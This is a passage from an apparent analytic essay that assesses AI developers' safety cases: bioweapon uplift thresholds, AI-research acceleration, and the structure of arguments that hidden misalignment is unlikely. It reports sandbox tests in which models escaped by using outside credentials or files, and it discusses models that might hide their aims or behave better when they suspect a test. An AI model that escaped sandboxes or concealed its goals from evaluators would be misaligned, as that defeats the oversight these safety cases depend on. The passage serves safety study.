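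For biological weapons, the company does claim inability: it says the model stays below its threshold for helping to create novel ones. In the exercises, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made subtle errors of judgement throughout. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the threshold but asks what higher number would have put it above. This matters because the pass is no evidence that the model is safe if no result would have counted as a failure.

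For AI research, the most important evidence comes from observing the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. By the time of Mythos 5.2, the evaluation group METR had estimated an acceleration inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz therefore disputes the company's decision that this model had not crossed the threshold. More tests of the model would do little to settle this disagreement, which is about how much faster the company is working.

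The misalignment claim is closest to DeepMind's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a weaker version of DeepMind's claim about stealth. Others are that the known forms of misalignment would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which is the completeness claim that any argument by elimination needs.

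Its overall conclusion that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four lines of support for it. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes and an examination of how the company trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

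That can be correct if the four lines of evidence are independent. Suppose we start from even odds, and each of the two "unlikely" lines alone would lower the credence in hidden misalignment to 0.2, and each of the two "somewhat unlikely" lines to 0.33. The likelihood ratios against hidden misalignment are then 4 and 2 respectively, and all four lines together lower the credence to 1/65, or about 0.015. But if a model can hide its aims from the current assessment, its predecessors might have done the same, and then the company's good experience with them adds little. If the lines within each pair overlap completely, the credence falls only to 1/9, or about 0.11. As with DeepMind's two abilities, the strength of the conclusion depends on how the parts are related, which can't be determined from the individual ratings.

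The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Praise in the review would be weak evidence, since a misaligned model would also have a motive to praise the assessment. However, a specific criticism could be checked and might be useful.

The report's argument originally covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, not Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives its coverage date as 15 July, almost four months before the release of Mythos 5.2. The new system card updates the earlier assessment of alignment risk and keeps the rating at "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating, although he calls such judgements "a function of vibes" that usually lead to good decisions. An external review as long as the three-month review of DeepMind's case would have trouble keeping up with Anthropic, which released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of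 each other.

The new evidence includes tests in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement on both, but chance could easily explain the difference from Opus 5.5, which did so in 3.3%. The tests also measure the rate of bad behaviour in an artificial setting, so the company needs a further argument to infer a low risk of catastrophe from the 3.1% figure.

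If the model's frequent suspicion of being tested made it more careful, the low sandbox figure overstates how well it would behave in real use. Anthropic had said that one limitation of its August argument was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, and interpretability research. Transcripts from real work are useful because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, though they cover only the situations that have come up so far.
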